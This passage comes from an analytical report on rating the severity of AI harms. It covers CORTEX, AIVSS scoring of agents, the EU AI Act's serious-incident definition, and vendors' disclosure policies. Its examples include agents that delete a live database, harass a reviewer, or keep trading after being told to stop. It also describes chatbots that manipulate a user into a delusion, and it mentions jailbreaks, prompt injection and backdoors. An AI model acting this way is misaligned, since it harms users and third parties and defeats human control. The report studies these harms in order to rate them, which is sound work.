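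Part of the compression comes from the formula for base risk, which flattens towards the top even though Muhammad and colleagues intend it to make severe combinations stand out. Base risk goes up by 0.451 when the product of likelihood and impact rises from 0 to 5, but by only 0.041 when the product rises from 20 to 25.

The impact levels matter more for harmful content. Level 5 covers physical harm, leaks of personal data and breaches of regulations, while level 4 includes reputational damage and systemic misinformation. A leaked phone number can therefore get the same impact rating as a death, and bad press for a company is rated one level lower. At a likelihood of 4, that one-level difference changes the final score by about 0.02.

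CORTEX scores whole groups, so the slur and the ready-to-print leaflet would both get 0.756 as toxic output. For the delusion, the score depends on which group the analyst picks. Trusting a chatbot on medical matters belongs under over-reliance (High), encouragement of harm under radicalisation (Moderate), and echo chambers under feedback loops (Low). Feedback loops rank last because only three incidents in the database fit the group, which sets its likelihood at 0. People are least likely to report slow, private harms like these, and CORTEX acknowledges that its sources suffer from underreporting.

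The system was tested in a simulation that randomly varied the inputs for ten of the groups around their chosen values and recalculated the scores. The scores mostly stayed close to their original values, which shows that small changes to the inputs change the scores only slightly. This is not evidence that a higher score means more harm. Testing that would require comparing the scores with an independent ranking of real incidents.

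### The customer's worst case

Both scales are meant to give a finding the same rating for every organisation. Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, argues that this is a mistake. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, accepts CVSS for flaws such as a chatbot that reveals another shopper's order, but holds that the severity of a safety finding depends on the client firm's product, audience and worst fears.

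The main example is a model that produces hateful language on demand. That text would damage the brand far more in marketing for a children's book than on an internal company page. The same finding could also have very different consequences for a bank and an entertainment app. Barlow would therefore have each customer agree a severity table in advance, based on the category of harm, the audience affected, the real-world exposure and the worst case. The cleverness of the jailbreak shouldn't count, because a crude prompt that produces something the customer dreads is more useful to know about than an elegant one that produces something harmless.

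The argument about audience is right, and it fills a gap in the MITRE category, which doesn't account for who sees the text. The argument also benefits Intigriti, which builds these tables with its customers and ends the article by inviting readers to book a call.

Its weakness is that it considers the worst case for the customer, who may not be the one harmed. Intigriti's tables are meant to reflect what a finding would have cost the customer. That works for the screenshot, where the customer is the victim, but less well for the leaflet, which need not carry the chatbot's name. If nobody traces the leaflet to the chatbot, the provider loses nothing, and a table based on cost would rate the finding near the bottom even though the minority bears all the harm. Such a table would also underrate the delusion unless the user's family sues.

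Separate tables also make findings hard to compare. A researcher who reports the same behaviour to five companies could get five different severity ratings, and each company could change its rating by rewriting its table. A fixed minimum rating for the most serious harms to users and third parties would limit this variation, and customers could still raise ratings to suit their own business.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

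European law has a definition that could supply such a minimum. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
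- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The screenshot doesn't qualify, because damage to a company's reputation is not on the list. The delusion might qualify as harm to health, which under the draft guidance includes serious psychological disease. The guidance calls a disease serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, so the outcome would meet that test if the user could no longer work or look after themselves. The leaflet probably doesn't qualify, because the guidance limits the clause on fundamental rights to large-scale and significant interference, and its examples are systems that discriminate in hiring, lending or identification.

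The duty to report such incidents under Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the start dates as December 2, 2027 for one group of these systems and August 2, 2028 for another. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they meet that duty, specifies that harm to health can be "mental and/or physical". Signatories must report what harm resulted and which person or group suffered it, both of which are needed to rate severity.

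Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. These deadlines would make a poor severity scale, because they would rank a wrecked power substation above a death. Their order more likely reflects how quickly the authorities may need to act.

The definition also describes harm that has happened, while a tester usually reports harm that could happen. The draft guidance notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls the first an AI incident and the second an AI hazard. An assessor can apply the definition to a hazard by asking whether its plausible outcome would be a serious incident. If so, the finding should be rated at least High, even if the customer's own table gives a lower rating. This threshold cannot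 rank findings that fall on the same side of it, but it is set by legislators rather than the company whose product is under test.

The law prohibits some third-party harms outright. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A rating scale should rate even one such image as severe, without waiting for evidence of how many people saw it.

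### Manipulation over many conversations

Manipulation is the hardest of these harms to rate because a tester may find little wrong with any single reply. According to CSET, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Manipulation is broader because it can also use true statements, as when a chatbot reminds a lonely user, each time they try to log off, that nobody else is awake to talk to.

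Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed their relatives by encouraging delusions or suicide. OpenAI has denied liability. Allegations like these can help a tester choose which behaviours to examine, but they can't show how common the behaviours are or how much harm they caused.

Suppose the user with the delusion has 30 conversations over six weeks. In the first, the user mentions the neighbours, and the chatbot replies that this sounds stressful. By the tenth, it asks what the neighbours have overheard. By the twentieth, it treats the mind-reading as a fact, and in the last it suggests cancelling the doctor's appointment. A tester who saw only the tenth conversation would find a polite question. A tester who rated all 30 from 0 to 4, giving the last a 3 and the others a 1, would get an average of about 1.1, and the finding would look minor.

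Taking the highest rating is better, but it still treats the last reply as an isolated piece of bad advice. The danger came from the weeks before it, when the user learned to trust the chatbot over other people, so the rating should cover the whole course of conversations. The tester would record how the belief changed, what the user gave up (sleep, friends, treatment), how long it took, and how many chances the chatbot had to change direction. The EU code calls for similar information after a serious incident, including start and end dates, the chain of events, the model's outputs and any pattern of near misses.

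A tester can't ethically lead an unwell person through 30 such conversations. One substitute is a scripted user who returns each day with a slightly firmer belief. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the tester has to keep that memory switched on. Scripted users can show that a chatbot goes along with a delusion, but not that a real person would have come to harm, so the impact rating still depends on clinical judgement.

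It is also hard to establish that an AI system caused a harm. The Commission's draft guidance treats the system as a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. This includes indirect causes, such as a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. For the user with the delusion, nobody can observe how the six weeks would have gone without the chatbot, and an unwell person might have stopped seeing their doctor anyway.

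Comparing groups of users is more promising. Suppose that 2 in every 100,000 people stop a treatment they need when they use a cautious version of a chatbot, and 3 in 100,000 do when they use a more flattering version. No individual case would prove that the chatbot was the cause, but across 50 million users, 500 more people would stop treatment with the flattering version. A rating based on one transcript can't capture this kind of harm, and a developer with usage data from both versions is far better placed to measure it than an outside tester.

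The amount of influence is a bad measure of how severe manipulation is. A chatbot that patiently talks a frightened user into seeing a doctor may change their beliefs just as much as a manipulative one would. Raters have to consider where the influence led and how the chatbot exerted it, in particular whether it relied on falsehoods or exploited the user's distress.

### Reputational damage and double counting

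Reputational damage to the provider could be a harm of its own or a consequence of other harms. In the screenshot case it was the only harm, since the bank's customers lost nothing and no third party suffered. A rating that leaves out the bank's reputation would therefore have no harm to cover in this case.

In the delusion case, the reputational damage results from the harm to the user. The provider's reputation suffers if newspapers report that its chatbot told a sick person to avoid doctors. Adding the two harms together counts the same event twice, and the amount of reputational damage depends largely on publicity.

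If an assessor rates the harm to the user and the harm to the provider from 0 to 4 each and adds the two ratings, the resulting ranking of findings can be perverse.

| Finding | User | Provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that could kill a user of a little-known app | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Advice that could make a user of a famous app ill for a week | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The famous app's finding ranks higher, although the other one could kill somebody. AIRA-F has a milder form of this problem, because a possible death raises the physical safety level and also the legal level, through the risk of a wrongful death claim. CORTEX gives each group a single impact level, which avoids adding the two, but its users can't tell from that level whether a person or a brand was at stake.

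One remedy is to count reputational damage only where it goes beyond harm that the assessor has already rated. The screenshot would keep its full rating, and the newspaper story about the sick user would not raise the rating. A company may still want to know that a story is likely, because it has to prepare a response. It can record that separately, as OWASP's method does with its reputation factor.

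None of this applies when the damaged reputation belongs to someone else. If a chatbot falsely tells people that a named teacher has a conviction for assault, the loss of reputation is the teacher's primary injury. The teacher may lose their job, and a correction may never reach everyone who read the claim. An assessor should rate this loss in full as harm to a third party. The same applies to a small firm whose customers are deceived by an AI-generated impersonation of it, even though MITRE would put that case in the same category as a provider's scandal.

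## How can harmful actions by AI agents be rated?

An AI agent can send a message, delete a file or spend money itself, whereas a chatbot's cruel or dangerous text causes harm through the people who read it, believe it or pass it on. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that OWASP had moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. The term covers AI systems with more permissions or independence than their task needs.

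### Three actions by one agent

Suppose a small online shop gives an agent access to its email account, payment card and order database. The agent then does three harmful things, invented here for comparison.

- The owner asks it to clear out old test orders. It deletes the live order database, which has no backup.
- The owner asks it to get a bad review taken down. It sends the reviewer 400 messages over a weekend, then writes to the reviewer's employer.
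- The owner asks it to restock candles for Christmas. It orders 90,000, which the shop can neither sell nor return, and the shop goes bankrupt.

The triad fits the deleted database well. The records are gone, which is a loss of integrity, and staff can't look up orders, which is a loss of availability. It is reasonable to call the loss of the live orders unauthorised because the owner authorised the agent to delete only the test orders, even though its permissions allowed the deletion, as with the deleted contracts. OWASP cites a December 2025 report in The Register of a similar accident, in which Google's coding platform deleted an entire drive.

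The harassment does not breach any of the systems involved. The email service delivered genuine messages from an account that the agent was allowed to use, and the reviewer's inbox still works. An analyst could record the 400 messages as a partial loss of availability for the inbox, but as many newsletters would get the same rating, and the rating would not reflect the letter to the employer.

The candle order is no easier to rate. The payment was valid and the supplier's records are accurate, so the shop has lost only money, which CVSS does not score. OWASP describes but does not score a similar case, in which a trading agent misreads a prompt, starts making high-risk trades and ignores commands to stop until staff disconnect it from the network.

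### Harm without an attacker

Nobody attacked the shop, which creates a second difficulty. The ease-of-attack ratings in CVSS don't suit an owner who made a reasonable request.

One option is to treat accidents as reliability problems and leave them out of severity ratings. That keeps the meaning of the score clear, but an accident often reveals something that an attacker could do on purpose. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent told to clear a cache deletes a computer's root directory, either because it misread the instruction or because somebody manipulated it through prompt injection. The damage is the same either way, so an analyst could rate the shop's lost database as if an attacker had caused it, and treat the accident as evidence that the attack would work.

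Another option is to treat an ordinary user as the attacker. OWASP does this in scoring a development mistake that leaves gaps in several agents' logs. It rates the privileges required as low, because a standard user can trigger the unlogged actions, and gives the flaw a CVSS base score of 5.3.

This produces a score, but privileges are a poor measure of how likely an accident is. An agent that deletes the wrong database in one in 50 clean-ups is far more dangerous than one that does so in one in 50 million, yet the user needs the same privileges in both cases. For accidents, recording how often the behaviour occurs in normal use would be more useful.

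Neither option helps rate the harassment. Even if an attacker had told the agent to send the messages, the analyst would still have no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability to record.

### The ten factors in AIVSS

AIVSS extends CVSS to agents. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

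OWASP bases the system on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. Its example is SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The flaw might score 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but it could do much more damage in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out scores from version 3.1 because the ratings behind them are not directly comparable. The assessor then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column shows plausible values for the shop's agent.

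| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as databases | 1 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain language drives its actions | 1 |
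| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
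| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 |

The shop's agent has a total of 6. The total feeds into two formulas:

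uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, arguing that a demonstration against an agent is often just text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

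The threat multiplier works poorly for accidents. If an agent deletes databases without anyone attacking it, there is no known exploit, so someone applying the multiplier literally would choose 0.5 and halve the uplift, even if a hundred customers had already lost their data. It would make more sense to treat accidents that have happened like attacks that have happened.

### A worked score

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant over many conversations. The assistant ends up giving inaccurate results, but the software that monitors its behaviour raises no alert. The attack takes skill, and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both Low, so the CVSS base score is only 2.1.

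OWASP gives this assistant 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and 0.5 for autonomy. The other three factors are 0, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no mitigation, the score is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the flaw from Low to High.

When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. The team could reduce the agent's independence, limit its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. This is also good advice for the case of the deleted database.

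OWASP also warns against giving much weight to the decimals. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both Critical, and a team should treat them as equally urgent. Seven of the ten worked examples are Critical and the other three are High, so without the decimals the ratings do little to distinguish them.

The AIVSS team is drafting a decision tree, based on SSVC, to help organisations decide how to act on a severity band. The tree is separate from AIVSS 0.8, which does not include one.

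### When the CVSS base score is zero

The two formulas are easier to understand when combined. Let f be the factor total divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. If there is no mitigation, then:

AIVSS score = (1 − f) × CVSS base score + f × 10

The result is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum score of 10. The more capable the agent, the more weight shifts from the CVSS score to the 10. If the CVSS score is zero, only the weighted 10 contributes to the result.

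For the shop's agent, f is 0.6 × 0.97, or 0.582. The harassment causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so its CVSS base score is 0 and its AIVSS score is 5.8, or Medium. This seems at first to be an improvement on CVSS, because the higher score might get the finding into a repair queue.

But every other finding with a base score of zero also gets 5.8, which would include the agent signing the shop's emails "Kind regards" when the owner prefers "Best wishes".

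| What the agent does | CVSS 4.0 base score | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the live order database | 6.9 | 8.7 | High |
| Harasses the reviewer | 0 | 5.8 | Medium |
| Bankrupts the shop with candles | 0 | 5.8 | Medium |
| Uses the wrong sign-off | 0 | 5.8 | Medium |

The score of 6.9 is based on the assumption that whoever gives the instruction is on the shop's internal network and has high privileges. OWASP uses the same ratings, including High for loss of integrity and availability, for a case in which an agent shuts down a city's water supply.

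The minimum score rises with the agent's abilities. If an agent had the maximum total of 10, every finding about it would score at least 9.7 by default, so the wrong sign-off would be rated Critical. The deployment settings in CORTEX cause a similar problem.

Counting only the factors that matter to the finding, as OWASP's examples sometimes do, would still not distinguish the harassment from the sign-off. In both cases, the agent wrote emails from a plain-language request and sent them without anyone's approval.

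AIVSS may be intended to rate only vulnerabilities and to exclude findings with a CVSS base score of zero, which arguably aren't vulnerabilities. Its description of the CVSS score as a baseline supports this reading. However, the reporting template in version 0.8 accepts a base score of 0 and has no severity label for "None". Excluding such findings would correctly leave the sign-off without a score, but it would also leave the harassment and the bankruptcy without one.

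### Amplifiers and impact axes

The ten factors are amplifiers, which give more weight to a harm the assessor has already recorded. An impact axis records a kind of harm that the rating would otherwise leave out. An assessor can tell them apart by keeping the agent the same and changing what happens to the victim. If the agent had sent the reviewer death threats instead of complaints, none of the ten factors would change, but the score on a scale for psychological harm would, so that scale is an impact axis.

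Amplifiers are still useful. If a person had to approve every message, the owner would probably have stopped the agent long before the 400th. Memory also matters because an agent that forgets the dispute overnight can't resume it the next morning. Some amplifiers also affect how likely the harm is, or how hard it is to investigate afterwards. But multiplying or adding to a score only makes sense once the score reflects the harm.

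Without an impact axis for harm to people, OWASP has to describe such harm in terms of the triad. In another of its worked examples, an attacker uses a deepfake, a convincing AI-generated imitation of a person, to extort a chief executive. OWASP notes that the attack targets the human and the data while the system stays available. It rates the losses of confidentiality and integrity as High, explaining the confidentiality loss as sensitive data lost through extortion, and gets a base score of 7.4. An assessor could use the same broad reading of the triad to raise the harassment's base score above zero, but another might reasonably refuse.

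A survey of the project's contributors also suggests that the scoring should account for whether an effect can be reversed. In December 2025, OWASP asked them to rank its ten categories of agent risk by severity. They put access control violations first, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and by manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, critical systems come seventh and goal manipulation comes last. The comparison is rough, because each example covers only one scenario, and the one for goal manipulation is mild. But the contributors ranked these two categories highly because they can have irreversible effects in the real world, and neither the ten factors nor the CVSS base score records whether an effect is irreversible.

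### The impact axis that AIVSS dropped

AIVSS used to have an impact rating for harm to people. Huang first proposed the system in about December 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. It combined conventional metrics for ease of attack, AI-specific metrics and impact metrics. The first calculator weighted these groups at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Both calculated impact as the average of four ratings, for confidentiality, integrity, availability and safety.

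A later draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, changed the suggested weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It also replaced safety with "societal impact", which covers broader harms such as discrimination and manipulation:

impact = (confidentiality + integrity + availability + societal impact) ÷ 4

Each rating runs from 0 (None) to 1 (Critical). If an assessor counts harassment as a societal harm and rates it Medium (0.55), the impact part is 0.1375. The wrong sign-off gets 0. The draft can therefore distinguish the two findings, but version 0.8 cannot.

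Raising societal impact from None to Critical adds at most 0.075 to a score that is supposed to run from 0 to 10. The same is true of safety in Huang's second calculator. Even the worst possible rating on every metric in the OWASP draft gives a total below 2, so every finding falls in the Low band. OWASP's own example, which includes prompt injection, poorly protected sensitive data and a high risk of discrimination, scores about 0.3.

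The AI-specific part of that draft also covered ethics, safety, money and reputation, but its scales mostly measured how well a company had prepared rather than what the AI did or whom it hurt. For reputational damage, a company scored 0.5 if it monitored social media for complaints but had no plan for dealing with them, and 0.2 if it had a crisis communication plan.

The draft then multiplied nine AI-specific scores together, so a zero for any one of them made the whole product zero. For example, if an agent scored zero for data sensitivity because it was fully protected, a high score for ethical implications would add nothing.

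Version 0.5 of OWASP's scoring system no longer had a separate impact part. It averaged the CVSS base score and the total for ten agent factors, then applied the threat multiplier. OWASP said this avoided "complex, opaque weightings", which is a fair criticism of the earlier drafts, but it could have simplified the weights without removing the impact part. TrustThink's catalogue entry, *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025), dates version 0.5 to July 30, 2025, and still lists ethical impact among its metrics, although that scale is no longer there.

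Version 0.5 suggested adding CVSS's optional notes on safety and on how hard it is to recover from an exploit. OWASP called the safety note "non-negotiable" for agents that control robots, vehicles or industrial processes, but the note doesn't affect the score. Version 0.8 drops the section containing this suggestion. Its description of roles still refers to "Impact Metrics", although the scoring method no longer has any.

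OWASP scored many of the same scenarios in versions 0.5 and 0.8, and the change between the versions also shows how much the scores depend on judgement and on the formula.

| Scenario | CVSS base score | Factor total, 0.5 | AIVSS 0.5 | Factor total, 0.8 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| City water shutdown | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
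| Missing logs | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

In the first scenario, an attacker plants malicious code in a library that the agent loads when it starts. In version 0.5, OWASP gave this attack a factor total of only 1, reasoning that the agent was the victim of an ordinary software attack and that its abilities hardly made things worse. In version 0.8, OWASP raised the total to 6.5. The new list of factors doesn't explain this increase, because the only completely new factor, language, scored 0. The final score rose mostly because the new formula never puts an unmitigated flaw below its CVSS score. Still, the more than sixfold change in the factor total suggests that two assessors could also disagree widely.

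AIVSS could keep its amplifiers and bring back an impact axis. The assessor would first rate the harm to the reviewer, using levels like those in CERT/CC's safety scale but with more room for psychological harm to one person. The amplifiers would apply only if that rating, or one of the triad ratings, was above zero. CJS already treats a capability gain of zero this way. For instance, if the harassment started at 4, the amplifiers for the shop's agent would raise it to 7.5, while the wrong sign-off would stay at 0.

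## Does rating these harms confuse security with content policy?

An impact axis for harm to people would require security teams to judge how badly a message hurts its reader. They usually answer the narrower question of whether someone has bypassed the rules on who may do what with a system. Some large technology companies want to keep the two questions separate and treat what a model may say as a matter of content policy.

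### Three companies' positions

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, separates security from safety most sharply. It rates security issues in the AI models it supplies as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical, but only if someone could exploit them to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It uses "AI safety" for unexpected behaviour that affects none of the three and falls outside the design described in the model card, the developer's document explaining what a model is for. Red Hat links safety issues with harmful content and does not class them as security vulnerabilities.

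In an article on business risk, Red Hat describes security and safety as both necessary, but it objects to mixing them. In a summary of its own research, it lists the "lack of distinction between security and safety issues" among the problems the industry needs to address.

Red Hat's own rules show how hard it is to separate security issues from safety issues. Its Low rating covers attackers who poison a model through further training so that it produces wrong or malicious output. A finding that a model writes hateful leaflets can therefore get a rating if an attacker poisoned the model, but not if its developer trained it carelessly. Red Hat also counts jailbreaking as a threat to security, although the text a jailbroken model writes may be only a safety issue.

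Microsoft accepts many reports of harmful content but does not rate them. It rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or to take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft classifies content issues, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and offensive language, only as in or out of scope for investigation.

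To decide which, Microsoft considers how deep the model's response goes, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. The first two resemble the questions an assessor asks about uplift. Microsoft therefore already weighs how serious a content issue is, but it records only a yes or a no. A single slur and a ready-to-print leaflet could both be in scope, and the classification would not show which matters more. Microsoft calls this its approach "at this stage" and invites reports that might help it improve the standards.

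The chipmaker NVIDIA objects instead to giving models CVE identifiers. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs, and argues that the weakness usually lies in that software. NVIDIA draws a comparison with SQL injection, where the database answers a malicious query as designed and the fault lies with the application that passed it the query. By the same reasoning, a model that follows a hostile prompt is applying its training, and the application around it should have caught the prompt or the reply.

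Before anyone gives a model an identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case. Its one exception is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted by tampering with the training data, because users can identify the compromised file and replace it.

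This is a good argument about where to file a flaw, but it doesn't show that the harm should go unrated. If the bank in the screenshot case should have filtered its chatbot's replies, the flaw is in the bank's application, and someone still has to decide how bad it is. NVIDIA also relies on the CVE Program's older definition of a vulnerability, which leaves out security policy.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

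Few vendors refuse AI reports outright. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

The researchers then sorted all 264 vendors by their approach. They classed 46 (17%) as proactive because these vendors state which AI reports they want or where to send them. Another 115 (44%) were silent on this. The remaining 103 (39%) were classed as restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly reject AI reports, while the other 96 have no reporting channel. Vendors with silent policies may still accept AI findings. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its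 policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

Where vendors do mention AI, their policies differ sharply by type of finding. These are some of the counts:

| Type of finding | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
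| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept a finding when its name describes a broken security property, but often reject it when the name describes what the model said. The row for harmful or insecure output probably overstates their interest in harmful text, because it also includes insecure output handling, an ordinary software flaw in which a program runs or displays a model's output without checking it.

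Piao and colleagues compared these policies with 320 reports in the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors, and concluded that most public incidents concern content safety. Their figures are less decisive. They put toxic content and false or misleading information at 47% combined, but the two broader groups that contain these categories, discrimination and toxicity (26%) and misinformation (15%), add up to only 41%. The database also depends heavily on news reports, which cover visible harms more than security flaws that a company fixes quietly. But even if content harms are not a majority, they are a large part of what the public experiences, and few vendors' policies ask for reports of them.

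### Text that users request for themselves

Someone who coaxes a chatbot into insulting them has not stolen anything or entered anyone else's account. Google gives this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks, which according to its policy affect only the "user's own session". Piao and colleagues compare the chatbot to a spell-checker, which will improve an abusive letter just as it would a kind one, though nobody could report that as a bug. On this view, the user has broken no security policy and the finding isn't a security matter.

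The argument works well for a slur that its requester reads and forgets, but badly when the text leaves the session. The minority that the leaflet vilifies and the town that depends on the water plant never used the chatbot, so it makes no difference to them that the user got the text in a private conversation. The argument also works badly for the user with the delusion, who in a sense asked for the replies but was too unwell to judge them.

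Some content rules are also rules about who may do what. Suppose a provider lets vetted researchers use its model to write working exploits and blocks everyone else. A stranger who jailbreaks the model gets something reserved for those researchers, much like someone who gets past a login page. If the provider instead forbids the model to write exploits for anybody, the rule looks more like content policy, but the stranger who jailbreaks the model still gets the same exploit.

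The objection is therefore correct that many of these findings are not vulnerabilities. They may still be harmful, and some may be more harmful than others.

### Rules that differ between providers and countries

A leaked password is a security problem everywhere, but people disagree about which text is unacceptable. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and legal in the United States. A companion app for adults may allow sexual content that a homework helper must refuse. If severity depends on such rules, the same reply could be a serious finding in one country or app and not a finding in another.

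But security policies vary too. One company lets all employees see each other's salaries, while another keeps them secret. Security teams therefore judge each system against its own rules, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes doing the same for models. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", and would have vendors write down that intent and scope in an extended model card. Red Hat defines a safety issue in nearly the same words, so the two largely agree on what these findings are, but they differ on whether the findings deserve a formal process like the one for vulnerabilities.

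The card might state that an image generator produces pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Anyone who gets violent pictures from it could then report a flaw. The card for a bare language model might state that it can produce hate speech, while the card for a product built on that model states that a separate detector blocks it. The hateful leaflet would then be a flaw in the product but not in the bare model. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announces a proposal by 34 authors in which each report likewise names the policies that the flaw violates.

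The weakness is that the vendor writes the card, so it can reduce the number of reports that count by promising less, while documenting its model thoroughly invites more complaints. Cattell and colleagues partly deal with this through a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for some purpose, reports about that purpose count even if the card never mentioned it. If a large share of users treated a general chatbot as a companion, its maker could no longer reject a report about a delusion by saying it never sold companionship. Cattell and colleagues do not set a threshold for common use.

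Differing rules are also less of a problem when rating harm than when deciding whether someone broke a rule. A person who stops taking a needed medicine on a chatbot's advice becomes just as ill under any country's laws. The objection still applies to text whose harm is disputed, such as blasphemy or a crude political joke, and rating such text as highly severe would mean taking sides.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

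For most software flaws, the vendor changes a few lines of code and customers install the update, but no line of code makes a model write abuse. Cattell and colleagues explain that a vendor may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. They add that users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, and that after a fix nobody can reproduce the original problem.

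NVIDIA reserves CVE identifiers for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". OpenAI, in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, argued that model security issues don't fit well in bug bounties because nobody can fix them directly.

Severity describes how bad a flaw is, not how easy it is to repair. The CVSS base score ignores whether a patch exists, and the optional metrics in version 3.1 lower a score slightly once the vendor releases an official fix. A flaw that nobody can fix would therefore keep its full score, which is sensible because people remain exposed to it.

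Vendors can also reduce a harm without removing its cause, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to block the Fable 5 jailbreak. Cattell and colleagues want each report to include sample inputs and outputs that software can check automatically, and want the vendor to repeat the check on later versions because a solved problem may return. Suppose 1,000 sample prompts draw 40 abusive replies before retraining and two afterwards. The vendor has cut the rate by 95% without a patch in the usual sense, and it can rerun the prompts on the next version to see whether the improvement has lasted.

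This approach changes what counts as a useful report. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly worthless, but a report of a simple, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Cattell and colleagues would apply the same standard to most model errors, but they recognise that some are unacceptable even once.

Vendors seem to care less about the difficulty of patching than their public arguments suggest. Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI findings. The most common was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight), followed by expected model behaviour (seven), poor reproducibility (five) and low risk (four). Inability to patch the problem accounted for only two. An impact rating could at least help with the most common reason, because a vendor that scores only security impact will find none in a report about self-harm,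 however well the reporter demonstrates the danger.

NVIDIA's point about identifiers is stronger. Customers use an identifier to find out which product to update, so attaching one to a single model is of little use if every model has the same weakness. Longpre and Appel also observe that a flaw in one model often affects similar models, but they recommend that reports go to every affected company instead of only the first. The two positions are compatible if a report can describe a weakness shared by many models without a separate catalogue entry for each.

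### Reports that would swamp security teams

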